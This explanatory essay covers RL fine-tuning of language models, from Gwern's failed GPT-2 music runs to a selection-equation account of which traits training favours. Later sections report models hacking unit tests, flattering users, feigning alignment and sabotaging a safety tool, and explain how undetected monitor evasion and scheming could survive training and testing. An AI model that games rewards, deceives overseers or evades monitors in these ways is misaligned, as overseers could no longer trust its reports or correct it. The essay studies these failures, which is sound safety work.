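*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes Gwern's attempt, between November 2019 and January 2020, to improve a small GPT-2 model that wrote folk tunes in ABC notation, which uses letters for notes. In each iteration, Gwern trained a reward model on the ratings so far, ran PPO against it and rated tunes from the new run. After about 23 iterations, Gwern had rated 7,429 pairs by hand, counting each tie twice, at roughly 200 an hour. Automatic ratings of broken or repetitive tunes brought the total to 25,508.

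The policy kept collapsing, at first within about 3,000 steps and later after as many as 9,000. A collapsed tune typically had a plausible title and key followed by constant repetition. One called "Portsmouth" repeated the note C dozens of times and ended by alternating between G and A.

Gwern had adapted OpenAI's published settings to longer texts and two consumer graphics cards:

| Setting | Published code | Music run |
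|---|---|---|
| Length of each text, in tokens | 24 | 256 |
| Rollouts per update | 512 | 18 |
| Starting KL coefficient | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Target KL divergence per text | 6 | 25 |

Gwern also cut the learning rate to $10^{-6}$, at least a tenfold reduction. With the looser KL settings, runs failed gradually, in a pattern Gwern calls a "double bounce". When Gwern restored the stronger penalty, the run was steady for a long period before a single abrupt collapse. The penalty therefore affected how the run failed, but a weak penalty cannot fully explain the failures.

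Gwern's looser KL target of 25 was stricter per token than OpenAI's target of 6, because it was spread over 256 tokens rather than 24. It allowed a divergence of about 0.10 per token, compared with 0.25 for OpenAI's, and restoring the target of 6 reduced Gwern's allowance to 0.02. Even so, a KL penalty is probably a poor guard against repetition. Models trained by prediction already tend to fall into loops, so once a tune has repeated a note many times, the reference model also assigns a high probability to another repeat, and each one adds little divergence.

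Almost every tune scored −1 because OpenAI's code required a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, a rule meant to make excerpts tidier for human raters. Poems usually passed, so Gwern noticed the rule only after switching to music. The collapses continued after Gwern removed the rule, so it cannot explain them.

Gwern's main suspicion was that the reward model had not learned enough, and the essay lists several possible reasons:

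- There were too few ratings. OpenAI had needed 60,000 for summarisation, and music may be harder.
- The tunes in each pair had nothing in common. OpenAI's raters compared different continuations of the same opening, so each choice carried more information.
- Gwern had chosen the training settings by intuition, without a systematic search.
- Automatic ratings of broken tunes outnumbered the hand ratings, so the reward model may have learned to recognise faulty notation instead of good music.

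The rating script printed in the essay has another possible fault. It should record a tie when both tunes are broken, but an earlier condition catches every such pair and marks the second tune as the winner. Because the script shuffled the tunes, the error added noise without consistently favouring any kind of tune. It could still have affected many labels, since the great majority of tunes were broken by the end.

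The evidence points to a fault in the reward model. When Gwern rated the collapsed tunes as bad and retrained the reward model, the policy stopped producing that pattern and collapsed into a different one. Unstable updates alone would not explain why the pattern changed each time the reward did. They could still have sped up the collapse, because a gradient estimated from 18 rollouts has about 28 times the variance of one from 512. Gwern never varied the batch size on its own, so we don't know how much it contributed.

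We can't tell from the run which of the four reasons on Gwern's list is right, because each would lead to the same weak reward model. Three of them could be tested quickly, since Gwern published the ratings and training the reward model took an hour at most. Training on a quarter, half and all of the ratings, apart from a held-out set of hand ratings used to measure accuracy, would show whether more ratings were still helping. Training without the automatic ratings would show whether they did harm, and a search over learning rates would test whether the settings were at fault. Testing the fourth reason, the effect of shared openings, would require new ratings.

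Gwern stopped the last run at about 7,000 steps, shortly before the expected collapse, and compared its tunes blind with those of the original model. The tuned model won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44% (the essay gives 46%). The 95% confidence interval is 38% to 51%, which is consistent with no effect or some harm, but with hardly any improvement. Gwern also sampled the two models differently, using a temperature of 0.95 for the tuned model and limiting the original to the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Even a decisive result could therefore have come partly from the sampling.

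### A stable run towards the worst text

The music runs at least looked wrong. In OpenAI's 2019 run with the reversed reward, the policy trained smoothly towards the explicit text that raters disliked most. Reversing the whole objective, $r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, would have rewarded drift and soon produced gibberish. The run that Ziegler and colleagues describe in effect maximised

$$-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

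If the reward's sign is reversed, the optimal policy multiplies each text's reference probability by $e^{-r/\beta}$. At a β of 0.5, this makes a text about 55 times more likely relative to one that scores two points higher. The KL penalty still works normally, so divergence, entropy and gradient norm can all look as they would in a successful run. The logged reward also rises if the software records it after the sign is reversed.

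A held-out measure of quality would distinguish a reversed reward from overoptimisation, because a reversed reward lowers quality from the first updates, while overoptimisation lowers it only after a period of improvement. Scoring a few pairs of responses where the better one is already known would reveal the reversal before training.

OpenAI also proposed letting labellers halt training when they saw something wrong, a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line. If labellers were rating the policy's output during that run, their correct low ratings would have trained the reward model to recognise explicit text more reliably, and the reversed objective would then have pushed the policy towards such text more effectively.

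### Instability after tool calls

Averages can also hide a problem that affects only part of the text. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this in agents that call tools, such as a search engine, and continue from the result. The tool's output can put the policy in situations the reference model rarely encountered, and these situations become more common as the agent learns to use tools.

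Microsoft logged the absolute log-ratio of each token's probabilities under the current and reference policies, and computed the 95th percentile separately for text written before any tool call and text written after one. The percentile stayed steady or fell for text before tool calls but grew throughout training for text after them, while the overall loss, reward, entropy and average KL divergence remained stable.

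Whole-batch statistics can hide a change that affects only tokens after tool calls. Suppose a batch has 10,000 tokens, of which 9,600 come before any tool call and have a log-ratio of 0.01, while 400 come after one and have a log-ratio of 0.05. If the log-ratio of 40 of the later tokens rises to 2, a probability ratio of about 7.4, the batch average rises only from 0.012 to 0.019. The 95th percentile for the whole batch stays at 0.01, but for tokens after tool calls it rises from 0.05 to 2.

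As a supporting measure, Microsoft tracked the effective sample size, usually defined as

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

for importance weights $w_i$. With 100 equal weights it is 100. If one weight grows to 10 while the others stay at 1, it falls to about 60, because a single sample now has much more influence. The value depends on the size of the window and batch, so its trend matters more than its level.

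Limiting what the tools could return suppressed the growth in extreme ratios. This is the best evidence that tool output was involved, although the experiments were small and short. It is less clear what the ratios mean for stability. If Microsoft's reference policy is a frozen starting model rather than the policy that generated the text, the growth in extreme ratios shows that the agent has drifted after tool calls, but not that PPO's updates have become noisier. Logging the ratio to each policy would settle this.

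Microsoft says that engineers often blame such failures on the optimiser, and that changing it may only delay them. A faulty mask that trains the policy on the tools' text could produce the same pattern, so engineers should print the tokens included in the loss before changing the algorithm. Microsoft has released its diagnostics as the open-source Post-Training Toolkit, which Hugging Face has built into its training library TRL.

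### Rolling back, changing course or stopping

Rolling back makes sense when a healthy checkpoint exists and the developer has a specific change to try. The checkpoint should predate the first warning, not just the fall in reward, which affects how many checkpoints to keep. Verma advises keeping only two on the training disk, because a full disk can end a run, and copying them to other storage. If checkpoints are saved every 20 steps, the two on disk reach back at most 40 steps, which may not be far enough if the warning came 100 steps earlier. For agents, Microsoft treats automatic rollback and a cap on KL divergence as essential. The cap should apply separately to text after tool calls, since the overall average can miss divergence there.

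Lowering the learning rate is appropriate when a run's gradient norm and mismatch are rising but its high-scoring texts are still good. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering it early did little harm. In their 8-billion-parameter model, halving the rate every 160 steps worked best, while accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition declined when the reductions were 204 steps apart. The number of passes through the data was a poor guide to when to lower the rate, since a run on a quarter of the problems collapsed later than one on the full set. If the rate is already low, as in Gwern's runs, or the high-scoring texts are bad, another reduction mostly delays the failure.

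The reward needs changing when people prefer random rollouts to high-scoring ones, or when it ranks the known pairs in the wrong order. Training should then restart from a checkpoint saved before the model learned the exploit. Scores from the old and new rewards are not comparable, so the developer should rescore the old rollouts with the new reward. If the reward code is sound but training reward rises while validation reward falls, Amazon recommends fewer steps or more varied data.

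A run should stop at once if its output is harmful or nobody can say what its reward measures. It should also stop when almost every prompt no longer provides a learning signal and no suitable prompts remain. If the base model rarely succeeds, Amazon advises fine-tuning it on examples first. Gwern gave up after three months and more than 40 hours of rating. It would have been better to pause when the reward model first failed to predict held-out ratings, because each later PPO run took up to a day and optimised a score already known to be unreliable.

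## Predicting which behaviours training will select

A stable run with a rising reward can still change the policy in unplanned ways. Some of these changes are predictable, because the update treats every property of a rollout alike, whether or not the reward's designers thought about it. A trait is any property that a rollout either has or lacks, such as flattery, an apology or a remark about the grader. Training tends to make a trait more common if rollouts that have it score higher, on average, than those that lack it.

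### Reward as selection

Take a single prompt, and suppose that training changes each answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward lies above the average reward $\bar r$:

$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar r\,\big]$$

Many small rounds of KL-penalised training with a resetting reference model would follow this rule, since each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. Let $q$ be the share of answers with the trait, $m_1$ their mean reward, and $m_0$ the mean reward of the others. Adding up the equation over all the answers with the trait gives $dq/dt = q\,(m_1 - \bar r)$. The average reward is $\bar r = q\,m_1 + (1-q)\,m_0$, so

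$$\frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a successful variant spreads through a population. The factor $q(1-q)$ makes the change slow when the trait is very rare or nearly universal. If the reward gap stays constant, the logarithm of the odds $q/(1-q)$ grows by the size of the gap per unit of time.

Suppose a trait starts in 1% of answers and has a reward gap of 0.5. After ten units of time, its odds have grown by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, from 1:99 to about 1.5:1, so it appears in 60% of answers. The share is 11% after five units and 95% after fifteen. With a gap of 0.1, the share after ten units is only 2.7%.

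The equation assumes exact averages over fresh rollouts, with no clipping, no entropy bonus and no term keeping the model close to a fixed reference. It also assumes that answers affect each other only because their probabilities must sum to 1, whereas in a real network they also affect each other through shared weights.

The plain policy gradient is slower with rare traits. If the trait's log-odds were the only adjustable weight, the factor $q(1-q)$ would be squared, as it is in the formula that Rad and colleagues derived for noisy verifiers. The same trait would then take about 220 units of time to reach 60%, including 190 to rise from 1% to 10%. The units are arbitrary because they depend on the learning rate, but the slow start means that a trait can look harmless for most of a run and then spread quickly.

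### How an unintended trait spreads

The equation depends only on the difference in mean reward between answers with a trait and answers without it, so a trait can spread without causing any reward. For example, a policy might check its work in 20% of its answers, which receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0. The phrase "let me verify" appears in half of the answers that check and a tenth of the others, but removing it would not change any answer's reward. Mean reward is still 0.56 with the phrase and 0.12 without it, a gap of 0.43 before rounding. As checking spreads to all answers, the phrase rises from 18% of answers to 50% and stops there, because every answer now receives 1 and the gap has disappeared.

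The reward gap has to exist among answers to the same prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, with success rates of 90% and 10%, and that a cheerful opening appears in 80% of answers to easy prompts and 20% of answers to hard ones. Across the whole dataset, cheerful answers earn 0.74 on average and the others 0.26. If the opening makes no difference to the success rate within either group, the equation gives no change in how often it appears. Estimates of selection from logged rollouts should therefore compare answers prompt by prompt.

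Penalising a behaviour does not reliably stop training from selecting it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn reward for completing a task and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Reward optimisation favours breaking the rule whenever the expected reward for doing so, after penalties, is higher than the reward for obeying it.

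Violations may become more common even when the monitor's penalty makes them score worse on average than following the rule. Suppose that 10% of rollouts break a rule, which adds 0.2 to their reward, and that the monitor deducts 1 when it detects the violation. It always detects the kinds of violation found in 3% of rollouts and never detects the kinds found in the other 7%. Violations therefore earn 0.1 less on average than following the rule, and at first their share falls slightly. But the undetected kinds earn 0.2 more than following the rule. After ten units of time they make up 36% of all rollouts, and the detected kinds have practically disappeared, so someone reading the monitor's log would think training had solved the problem.

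Baum also argues that longer training can reduce safety by making the agent better at evasion. The paper adds that separate alignment training may not help if the agent can distinguish it from task training, because the agent can learn to follow the rules only during alignment training.

### Traits that never appear

If $q$ is zero, so is its rate of change. A trait that occurs once in a million rollouts has a 90% chance of never appearing in a run of 100,000, in which case no reward can act on it directly. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* builds on this limit to argue that exploration determines which possible motives the reward function ever evaluates, so developers should pay attention to what a model tries as well as to what they reward.

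Making a trait rarer before training mostly just delays its spread. In the replicator equation with a gap of 0.5, lowering the starting rate from 1% to one in a million delays the trait by about 18 units of time. Lowering the rate prevents the trait only if the run ends before the trait spreads or if sampling never produces an example.

A strategy can also be new as a whole even though its parts were common. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) study this with a small artificial grammar, so that they know exactly what pretraining contained. They pretrained a Transformer on chains of elementary symbol rewrites and then rewarded only correct final answers. The resulting model solved held-out problems.

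### Selection, improvement and spillover

Shared weights add further terms to the equation. The expected reward is $J = q\,m_1 + (1-q)\,m_0$, and all three quantities on the right depend on the weights $\theta$. If the weights follow the gradient of $J$, the product rule gives

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \nabla q \cdot \nabla J = (m_1 - m_0)\,\lVert \nabla q \rVert^2 + q\,\nabla q \cdot \nabla m_1 + (1-q)\,\nabla q \cdot \nabla m_0.$$

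The first term is direct selection, and it has the same sign as the reward gap. The other two are side effects of improvement. If the weight changes that make answers better also make the trait more likely, the trait spreads even when the reward gap is zero. For example, learning to write longer solutions might raise accuracy and also leave more room for remarks about the grader.

*Select and Improve* (2026) finds a similar division in reasoning ability. Training can improve a strategy, or it can select for each problem a suitable strategy that was already in the pretraining data. In some of the experiments, selection contributed more than improvement.

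The side effects of training are hard to predict. In *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, megasilverfist (2026) describes a contest to predict how fine-tuning a model towards or away from each of 24 tendencies would change the others. A score of 0 meant no information, and measurement noise limited the best possible score to about 0.85. The winning outside entry scored 0.36, or 0.28 if the effects it left blank count as predictions of no change. A theory based on human psychology scored 0.30. The contest used supervised fine-tuning, where the developer chooses the training texts. In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on its own output, which changes as training proceeds, so side effects are probably harder to predict.

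Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes to replace informal arguments about such effects with measurement. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper's co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. The team tested the framework on several models and reinforcement learning pipelines, and also evaluated anti-scheming training, which is meant to stop models from covertly pursuing goals of their own. Apollo Research hopes that knowing which pressures favour a misaligned trait will let developers remove the cause instead of training against the symptom.

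Small reward gaps are hard to detect with any method that measures selection. If 100 of 10,000 rollouts have a trait and rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the reward gap is about 0.05, so a true gap of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Yet over 100 units of time, that gap would multiply the trait's odds by 148.

Chance also affects which behaviours training selects. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, using the model's own ratings of its answers from 0 to 9 as the reward. Thirty runs used one rating question and thirty used another. One of the resulting models claimed human-like feelings, another praised the Party, and another announced that its draft deserved full marks. The scorer changes along with the policy in this setup,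 so chance differences early in training can grow. A fixed reward should give more uniform results. Zhong calls the work a toy project, but it shows that the starting model and prompts can determine little about the behaviour that training produces.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on the conclusion. Safety researchers worry about it more than about most traits, because a policy that reasons this way may behave well only while it expects to be graded. Reward-seeking isn't necessary for a high score, since a policy could in principle memorise a good action for every training task without representing reward.

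*Physics of RL* uses a small mathematical model to ask when reward-seeking would win anyway. Every rollout in an environment, meaning one type of training task, either is reward-seeking or is not. With $p$ as the probability of reward-seeking, the expected reward is

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,l,$$

where $s$ is the average reward of reward-seeking rollouts and $l$ the average reward of the others. The essay calls $l$ the local skill, because it consists of habits that work in one environment and may be useless elsewhere. Each of $p$, $s$ and $l$ is a sigmoid of its own adjustable number: $p = \sigma(z)$, $s = \sigma(x)$ and $l = \sigma(y)$. Gradient ascent on $R$ then moves these numbers at the rates

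$$\dot z = a_z\, p(1-p)(s-l), \qquad \dot x = a_x\, p\, s(1-s), \qquad \dot y = a_y\,(1-p)\, l(1-l).$$

The constants $a$ are learnabilities, which set how fast each quantity responds to training. The first equation is the selection equation again, with $s-l$ as the reward gap. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it, so the gap can change.

While reward-seeking is rare, the policy gets little practice at it, and the local skill improves at nearly full speed. Training selects reward-seeking if it becomes common before the local skill catches up, or if the policy improves at reward-seeking so quickly that the local skill never catches up.

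Adding environments can change which behaviours training selects. Suppose there are $N$ identical environments and a fraction $c$ of every update carries over to each of the others. Learning is then $1 + (N-1)c$ times as fast as in a single environment. With 100 environments, the policy learns reward-seeking 10.9 times as fast if its $c$ is 0.1, because every environment contributes to it. It learns a local skill with a $c$ of 0.001 only 1.1 times as fast, because it has to learn each such skill almost from scratch.

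A simplified case shows how much diversity this takes. Suppose reward-seeking always earns 0.8 and transfers completely between environments, while the local skill starts at 0.5 and doesn't transfer at all. Both are equally learnable. For reward-seeking to make up half of the rollouts by the time the local skill also reaches 0.8, the run needs about 123 environments if reward-seeking starts at 1% of rollouts, and about 1,200 if it starts at 0.1%.

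The full model behaves similarly. *Physics of RL* calls the smallest sufficient number of environments the critical diversity, and finds that plotting it against the starting probability on logarithmic axes gives a nearly straight line. The paper also simulates up to 10,000 environments with different starting points and learnabilities, where transfer between two environments depends on how similar they are. Reward-seeking still rose with diversity as long as it brought an advantage on average and did not transfer worse than local skills. The simulations rescaled the distances between environments to make different cases comparable, so the slopes are meaningful but the absolute values of the critical diversities are not.

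### What the toy model leaves out

The author warns against taking the model's details seriously. It sorts every rollout into one of two classes, treats reward-seeking as a single number, adds up transfers linearly, and keeps the two skills separate. In practice, a reward-seeking policy would probably use its local skills as well, which would make reward-seeking easier to select than the model implies. Length penalties would make it harder to select, as would a reward whose workings the policy could not infer.

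The prediction also assumes that reward-seeking transfers better, and it depends mostly on this assumption. Evidence from other agents suggests that a single measure of similarity may not capture transfer. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove how they generalised. If that holds for language models, whether reward-seeking spreads may depend on how conspicuous the grader is in each task, and adding tasks with inconspicuous graders might do little to spread it.

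One reader of the essay also objected that the toy model ignores the resources needed to learn and use each skill. If general reward-seeking replaces hundreds of separately learned skills, training should favour it for that reason alone, however rare it was at the start. If it only adds a layer of reasoning to skills that the policy needs anyway, training should not favour it. Determining which case applies requires empirical evidence, which the toy model can't provide.

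The author told another reader that the intended contrast was between simply taking actions that score well and thinking about the grading process in order to score well. The reader objected that this conflates whether a policy plans ahead or acts from habit with whether it treats the grading process as part of the world it can act on. A planner could pursue a good grade without ever considering tampering with the grader. A further comment pointed out that arithmetic also transfers between environments, so good transfer alone does not identify reward-seeking.

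The author thinks existing large training runs are too complicated for testing these ideas. He or she proposes building small language models in which researchers can set or measure the reward gap, the learnabilities and the transfer, and then checking whether the equations predict how the models develop.

### Different motives with the same score

*Physics of RL* starts from a more general idea, the behavioural selection model, which predicts that cognitive patterns gain influence when the behaviour they produce causes training to strengthen them. A cognitive pattern is any computation in the model that affects its actions, perhaps only in some contexts, and its influence is the difference it makes to those actions. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends cognitive patterns as a better vocabulary for describing language models.

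A motive here is a pattern that favours whatever actions the model expects to lead to a particular outcome. One can predict how training will affect a motive by locating its outcome on a diagram of causes and effects. For example, a programming agent's reward might be the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Passing tests raises the reward, the reward strengthens the patterns behind the agent's actions, and those patterns influence the deployed model. Training selects for a motive if its outcome lies on this chain or shares a cause with something on it.

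A motive's fitness can depend on the agent's options. For example, an agent may want to raise the reward recorded in a log file. If the best way to do so is to pass the tests, training strengthens the motive. If the agent can instead edit the file without affecting the reward that the optimiser uses, the edit gives the motive no advantage in training.

Several very different motives can score equally well:

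| Motive | Why it earns a high reward | Likely behaviour if developers openly offer reward for misbehaving | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward is the goal | Accepts the offer | Follows whatever seems to be graded |
| Influence-seeking | Reward keeps the motive in the deployed model | Declines, to avoid retraining | Avoids anything that would get the model withdrawn |
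| Scheming | Influence serves some other long-term goal | Declines, if it recognises the test | Tries to gain lasting power |
| A mixture of narrower motives | Each one suits some of the training tasks | Depends on which motives the offer triggers | Depends on the mixture |

The schemer's long-term goal could be almost anything, and the standard example is maximising the number of paperclips in the distant future. High reward in training preserves the model and its goal, so the schemer behaves exactly as a reward-seeker would until it sees a better opportunity to pursue that goal. A mixture, by contrast, might include a preference for passing tests, a habit of flattering users and a rule about closing brackets, with no overall aim.

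Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* groups reward-seeking with other motives that aim at selection itself or at one of its close causes. According to the paper, there is no special reason to expect reward-seeking over the others, and it is far from certain that any of these motives will arise.

The selection equation shows why behaviour in training can't settle which motive a model has. Under the idealised rule, the odds of one motive against another after time $t$ are

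$$\frac{q_A(t)}{q_B(t)} = \frac{q_A(0)}{q_B(0)}\; e^{(m_A - m_B)\,t}.$$

If both motives always earn the same reward, the exponential stays at 1, and the starting odds decide the outcome however long training lasts. The same formula applies to an observer trying to infer the motive from behaviour. If both motives produce the same behaviour, observing it gives no evidence for one over the other.

If the reward has flaws, the motive that developers intended usually earns slightly less than the maximum, because an honest agent will not exploit a faulty test. The intended motive may still survive training. Suppose it earns 0.95 and drives 99% of rollouts, while a rival motive earns 1 and drives the other 1%. After ten units of time the rival drives only 1.6% of rollouts, and it needs about 92 units to reach half. How far developers optimise therefore matters as much as which motive earns the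 most reward.

### What decides between equal motives

When different motives earn equal reward, the outcome depends on how likely each was at the start and on the network's own biases. The behavioural selection model's arguments about these two factors are much less secure. Pretraining on human text might make the intended motive likely from the beginning, especially if developers describe it clearly. A single general motive might take fewer parameters than a large mixture of habits, which would favour reward-seeking and scheming. A bias towards speed might favour the mixture, since a habit needs no chain of reasoning about how to be selected. A scheming model that spends all of training earning reward might lose the machinery it doesn't use for that and become a plain reward-seeker.

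The most disputed argument for expecting training to produce schemers is that there are far more possible schemers than reward-seekers, because almost any long-term goal can lead to scheming. Critics reply that the number of goals is not evidence until someone shows how likely a neural network is to learn each one. A million possible goals with a combined probability of one in a million would add almost nothing to the chance of scheming. This reply seems right, and nobody has yet measured these probabilities.

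Developers also select among models by testing them, discarding some and adjusting the training of others. An open and sincere offer of reward for misbehaviour should expose a reward-seeker, but it will not reliably expose a schemer, which has a reason to pass the test. Repeated testing could therefore remove reward-seeking and leave scheming, the more dangerous motive, unless developers can also catch models that behave differently when they believe nobody is watching.

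A more basic criticism of the behavioural selection model is that it leaves out reflection. A capable system may think about its own aims and revise them, exchange ideas with other copies of itself through shared memory, or continue to learn after deployment. Proponents of the model accept this and say reflection might turn out to be the main source of AI motives. They compare it with human culture, which explains much that selection among our ancestors does not. The omission probably matters less for current AI models, which lose coherence over very long tasks.

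### Whether trained models pursue reward

An older school of thought objects to describing reward as something a model pursues. In the policy gradient, reward is a multiplier on an update to the weights. The optimiser uses it to strengthen or weaken the computations that produced a text, and the model itself does not receive it. On this view, reward shapes the model, but the trained model need not represent reward or pursue it. An agent rewarded for picking up litter may acquire a habit of grabbing litter when it sees some, without having any concept of reward.

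This school also argues that selection explains less than it seems to. The policy writes its own training data, so the optimiser can strengthen only behaviours that the policy already samples. Suppose a policy tries an obvious hack early in training, is penalised a few times and stops trying. A subtler version of the hack might receive more reward than any other behaviour, but the policy never samples it. In that case, we can't predict the result from which behaviour would score highest. Many current models probably finish training without learning hacks that would have increased their reward.

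The selection and chisel accounts agree about how the update works and that it could reinforce a reward-seeking pattern, but they disagree about how often it will. The toy model suggests that this depends on how often reward-seeking appears in the first rollouts, how much better it scores, and whether it transfers. The selection account is more likely to be right about a long run on varied tasks with conspicuous graders, and the chisel account about a short run that starts from a model with firm habits.

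*RL creates split personas* argues that heavy training teaches a model to adopt whichever character is most likely to earn reward in each context. The same model could then cheat freely on programming tests and seem honest in conversation. The essay offers this as an interpretation of known behaviour and reports no new experiments. If the essay is right, the question of whether a model is a reward-seeker has no single answer, because it would depend on the context.

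This uncertainty makes it risky to intervene on a model's motives. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, discusses inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits a hack so that the model learns to hack because of the instruction rather than from a general desire for reward. Researchers cannot yet predict whether the method will work as intended or will instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to features of the training environments.

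Puria has a similar worry about removing knowledge of grading from a model's training data. Current models tend to satisfy automated graders to the letter, but make at least some effort to understand what a human user means. They can behave differently in the two situations because they can distinguish them. A model trained on less information about automated graders might still learn to comply to the letter, since that earns reward, but apply the habit to tasks in general, including requests from people. Puria does not consider this the most likely outcome, and supports removing details of specific test environments while advising against removing general knowledge of how developers train and oversee models.

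## Checking which behaviours training has selected

The selection equation predicts that a trait will spread if it is correlated with higher reward, but finding the trait in a finished model doesn't show that the reward caused it. Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or the wording of the test could also have produced it. To trace a behaviour to the reward, researchers need measurements from several points in the run and a comparison with a run that used a different reward, and few published cases have both.

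### Measuring a trait during and after a run

A developer can run saved checkpoints on the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, and count the answers that have the trait. Log-odds are better than percentages for comparing these counts, because in the selection equation they grow in proportion to the reward gap. On that scale, a rise from 2% to 20% is as large as one from 20% to 75%. If none of 600 answers has the trait, the trait's true rate could still be as high as 0.5%.

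Testing a single checkpoint can give a misleading picture of the behaviours training has selected. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained open models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). In some long runs, the reward collapsed almost to zero, and then the model learned to exploit the loopholes again, more robustly than before. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run would have looked harmless.

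A rising rate still leaves the cause open. The run needs a twin with the same starting model, prompts and settings, but with one reward term removed or one loophole closed. If $q$ is the share of answers with the trait, the effect of the term is

$$(q_{\text{end}} - q_{\text{start}})_{\text{with the term}} - (q_{\text{end}} - q_{\text{start}})_{\text{without it}}.$$

Suppose flattery rises from 5% to 30% in a run with the reward term and from 5% to 12% in an otherwise identical run without it. The term then accounts for 18 points of the increase, and something common to both runs accounts for the other 7. Each version needs several random seeds, because Zhong's 60 self-rewarded runs ended with very different personalities by chance.

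Researchers have built small environments for such comparisons. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the program that tests its answer. The measured reward is separate from the true reward, so researchers can count hacks exactly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* gives a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a programming task whose tests it can overwrite, and a medical conversation task that partly rewards flattery. It tests penalties for detected hacks and changes to the prompt, and compares the results with training in a version without the loophole. Models trained with the best of these remedies performed as well as models trained without the loophole.

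Tests outside the training tasks show how far a trait has spread, but an apparent result can come from the judge that scores them. Golechha's team began with tests designed for Claude, Anthropic's model. On smaller open models, the original graders marked gibberish, confusion and philosophical remarks about self-preservation as misaligned. The team replaced these graders with one stricter judge. They also dropped a test that required the model to decode a cipher, because most open models lacked the skill and scored zero.

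### Pleasing the rater

OpenAI's 2019 summarisation models, the "smart copiers", are an early case with usable counts. The project trained one policy directly from GPT-2 and another from a version that had first learned to imitate human summaries. OpenAI counted how many sentences each model lifted whole from the source, and the researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset for accuracy:

| Model | Copied sentences: news | Copied sentences: Reddit | Accurate summaries: news | Accurate summaries: Reddit |
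|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8.3% | 3.7% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after reinforcement learning | 97.5% | 71.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 16.4% | 3.1% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Supervised model after reinforcement learning | 30.4% | 6.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

When training began from plain GPT-2, it multiplied the odds of copying a news sentence by about 430. The policy also learned where to copy from. It copied the start of a Reddit post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time if the post opened with a greeting or similar filler.

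The supervised model copied more news sentences than GPT-2 before reinforcement learning and far fewer afterwards, so the starting rates can't explain the later difference. Copying may have brought the supervised model less of an advantage because the sentences it wrote itself were more often true. This explanation fits the news articles, but on Reddit the two starting models were about equally inaccurate, and copying still rose to only 6.0% when training started from the supervised model.

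The counts also don't show whether the raters preferred copied sentences because they were accurate or because they were easy to check. The raters even preferred the first three sentences of an article to a human-written summary, which suggests that they were rewarding ease of checking. A second run in which raters were told to penalise copying would distinguish between these explanations.

A much larger case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The new version flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. Its training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI concluded that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. People tend to rate agreement highly, so the selection equation predicts this result. But the update combined several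 changes, so its failure doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

### Exploiting the scorer

Flattery doesn't work on a program that checks answers, but a policy may be able to interfere with the program. In 2025 OpenAI described a run in which a reasoning agent had to complete partly written software so that all the unit tests passed. During training the agent found two hacks that worked in nearly all the environments, and each spread rapidly until staff noticed. A second model that monitored the agent's reasoning and actions was very successful at flagging attempts to use them.

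*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, examines what else a policy learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, then trained it in programming environments from Anthropic's real training runs. Some versions of the model received this information as hints in the prompt, while others first learned it from synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers. The hacks included ending a program before its tests could run and altering the test report.

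A model that learned to cheat in training also behaved differently on tasks unlike the training tasks. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to be aligned. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment, although nobody had trained it to deceive. Further training on human preferences made it behave well in ordinary conversation but left it misaligned in programming tasks, so a test based only on conversation would have missed the misalignment.

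Training prompts that strictly forbade hacking led to more misalignment in other behaviour, while prompts that permitted it led to much less. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns to break rules in general, while a model with permission learns only a way to finish the task. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already permits hacking in prompts used to train Claude, a technique called inoculation prompting, as a safeguard against undetected hacks.

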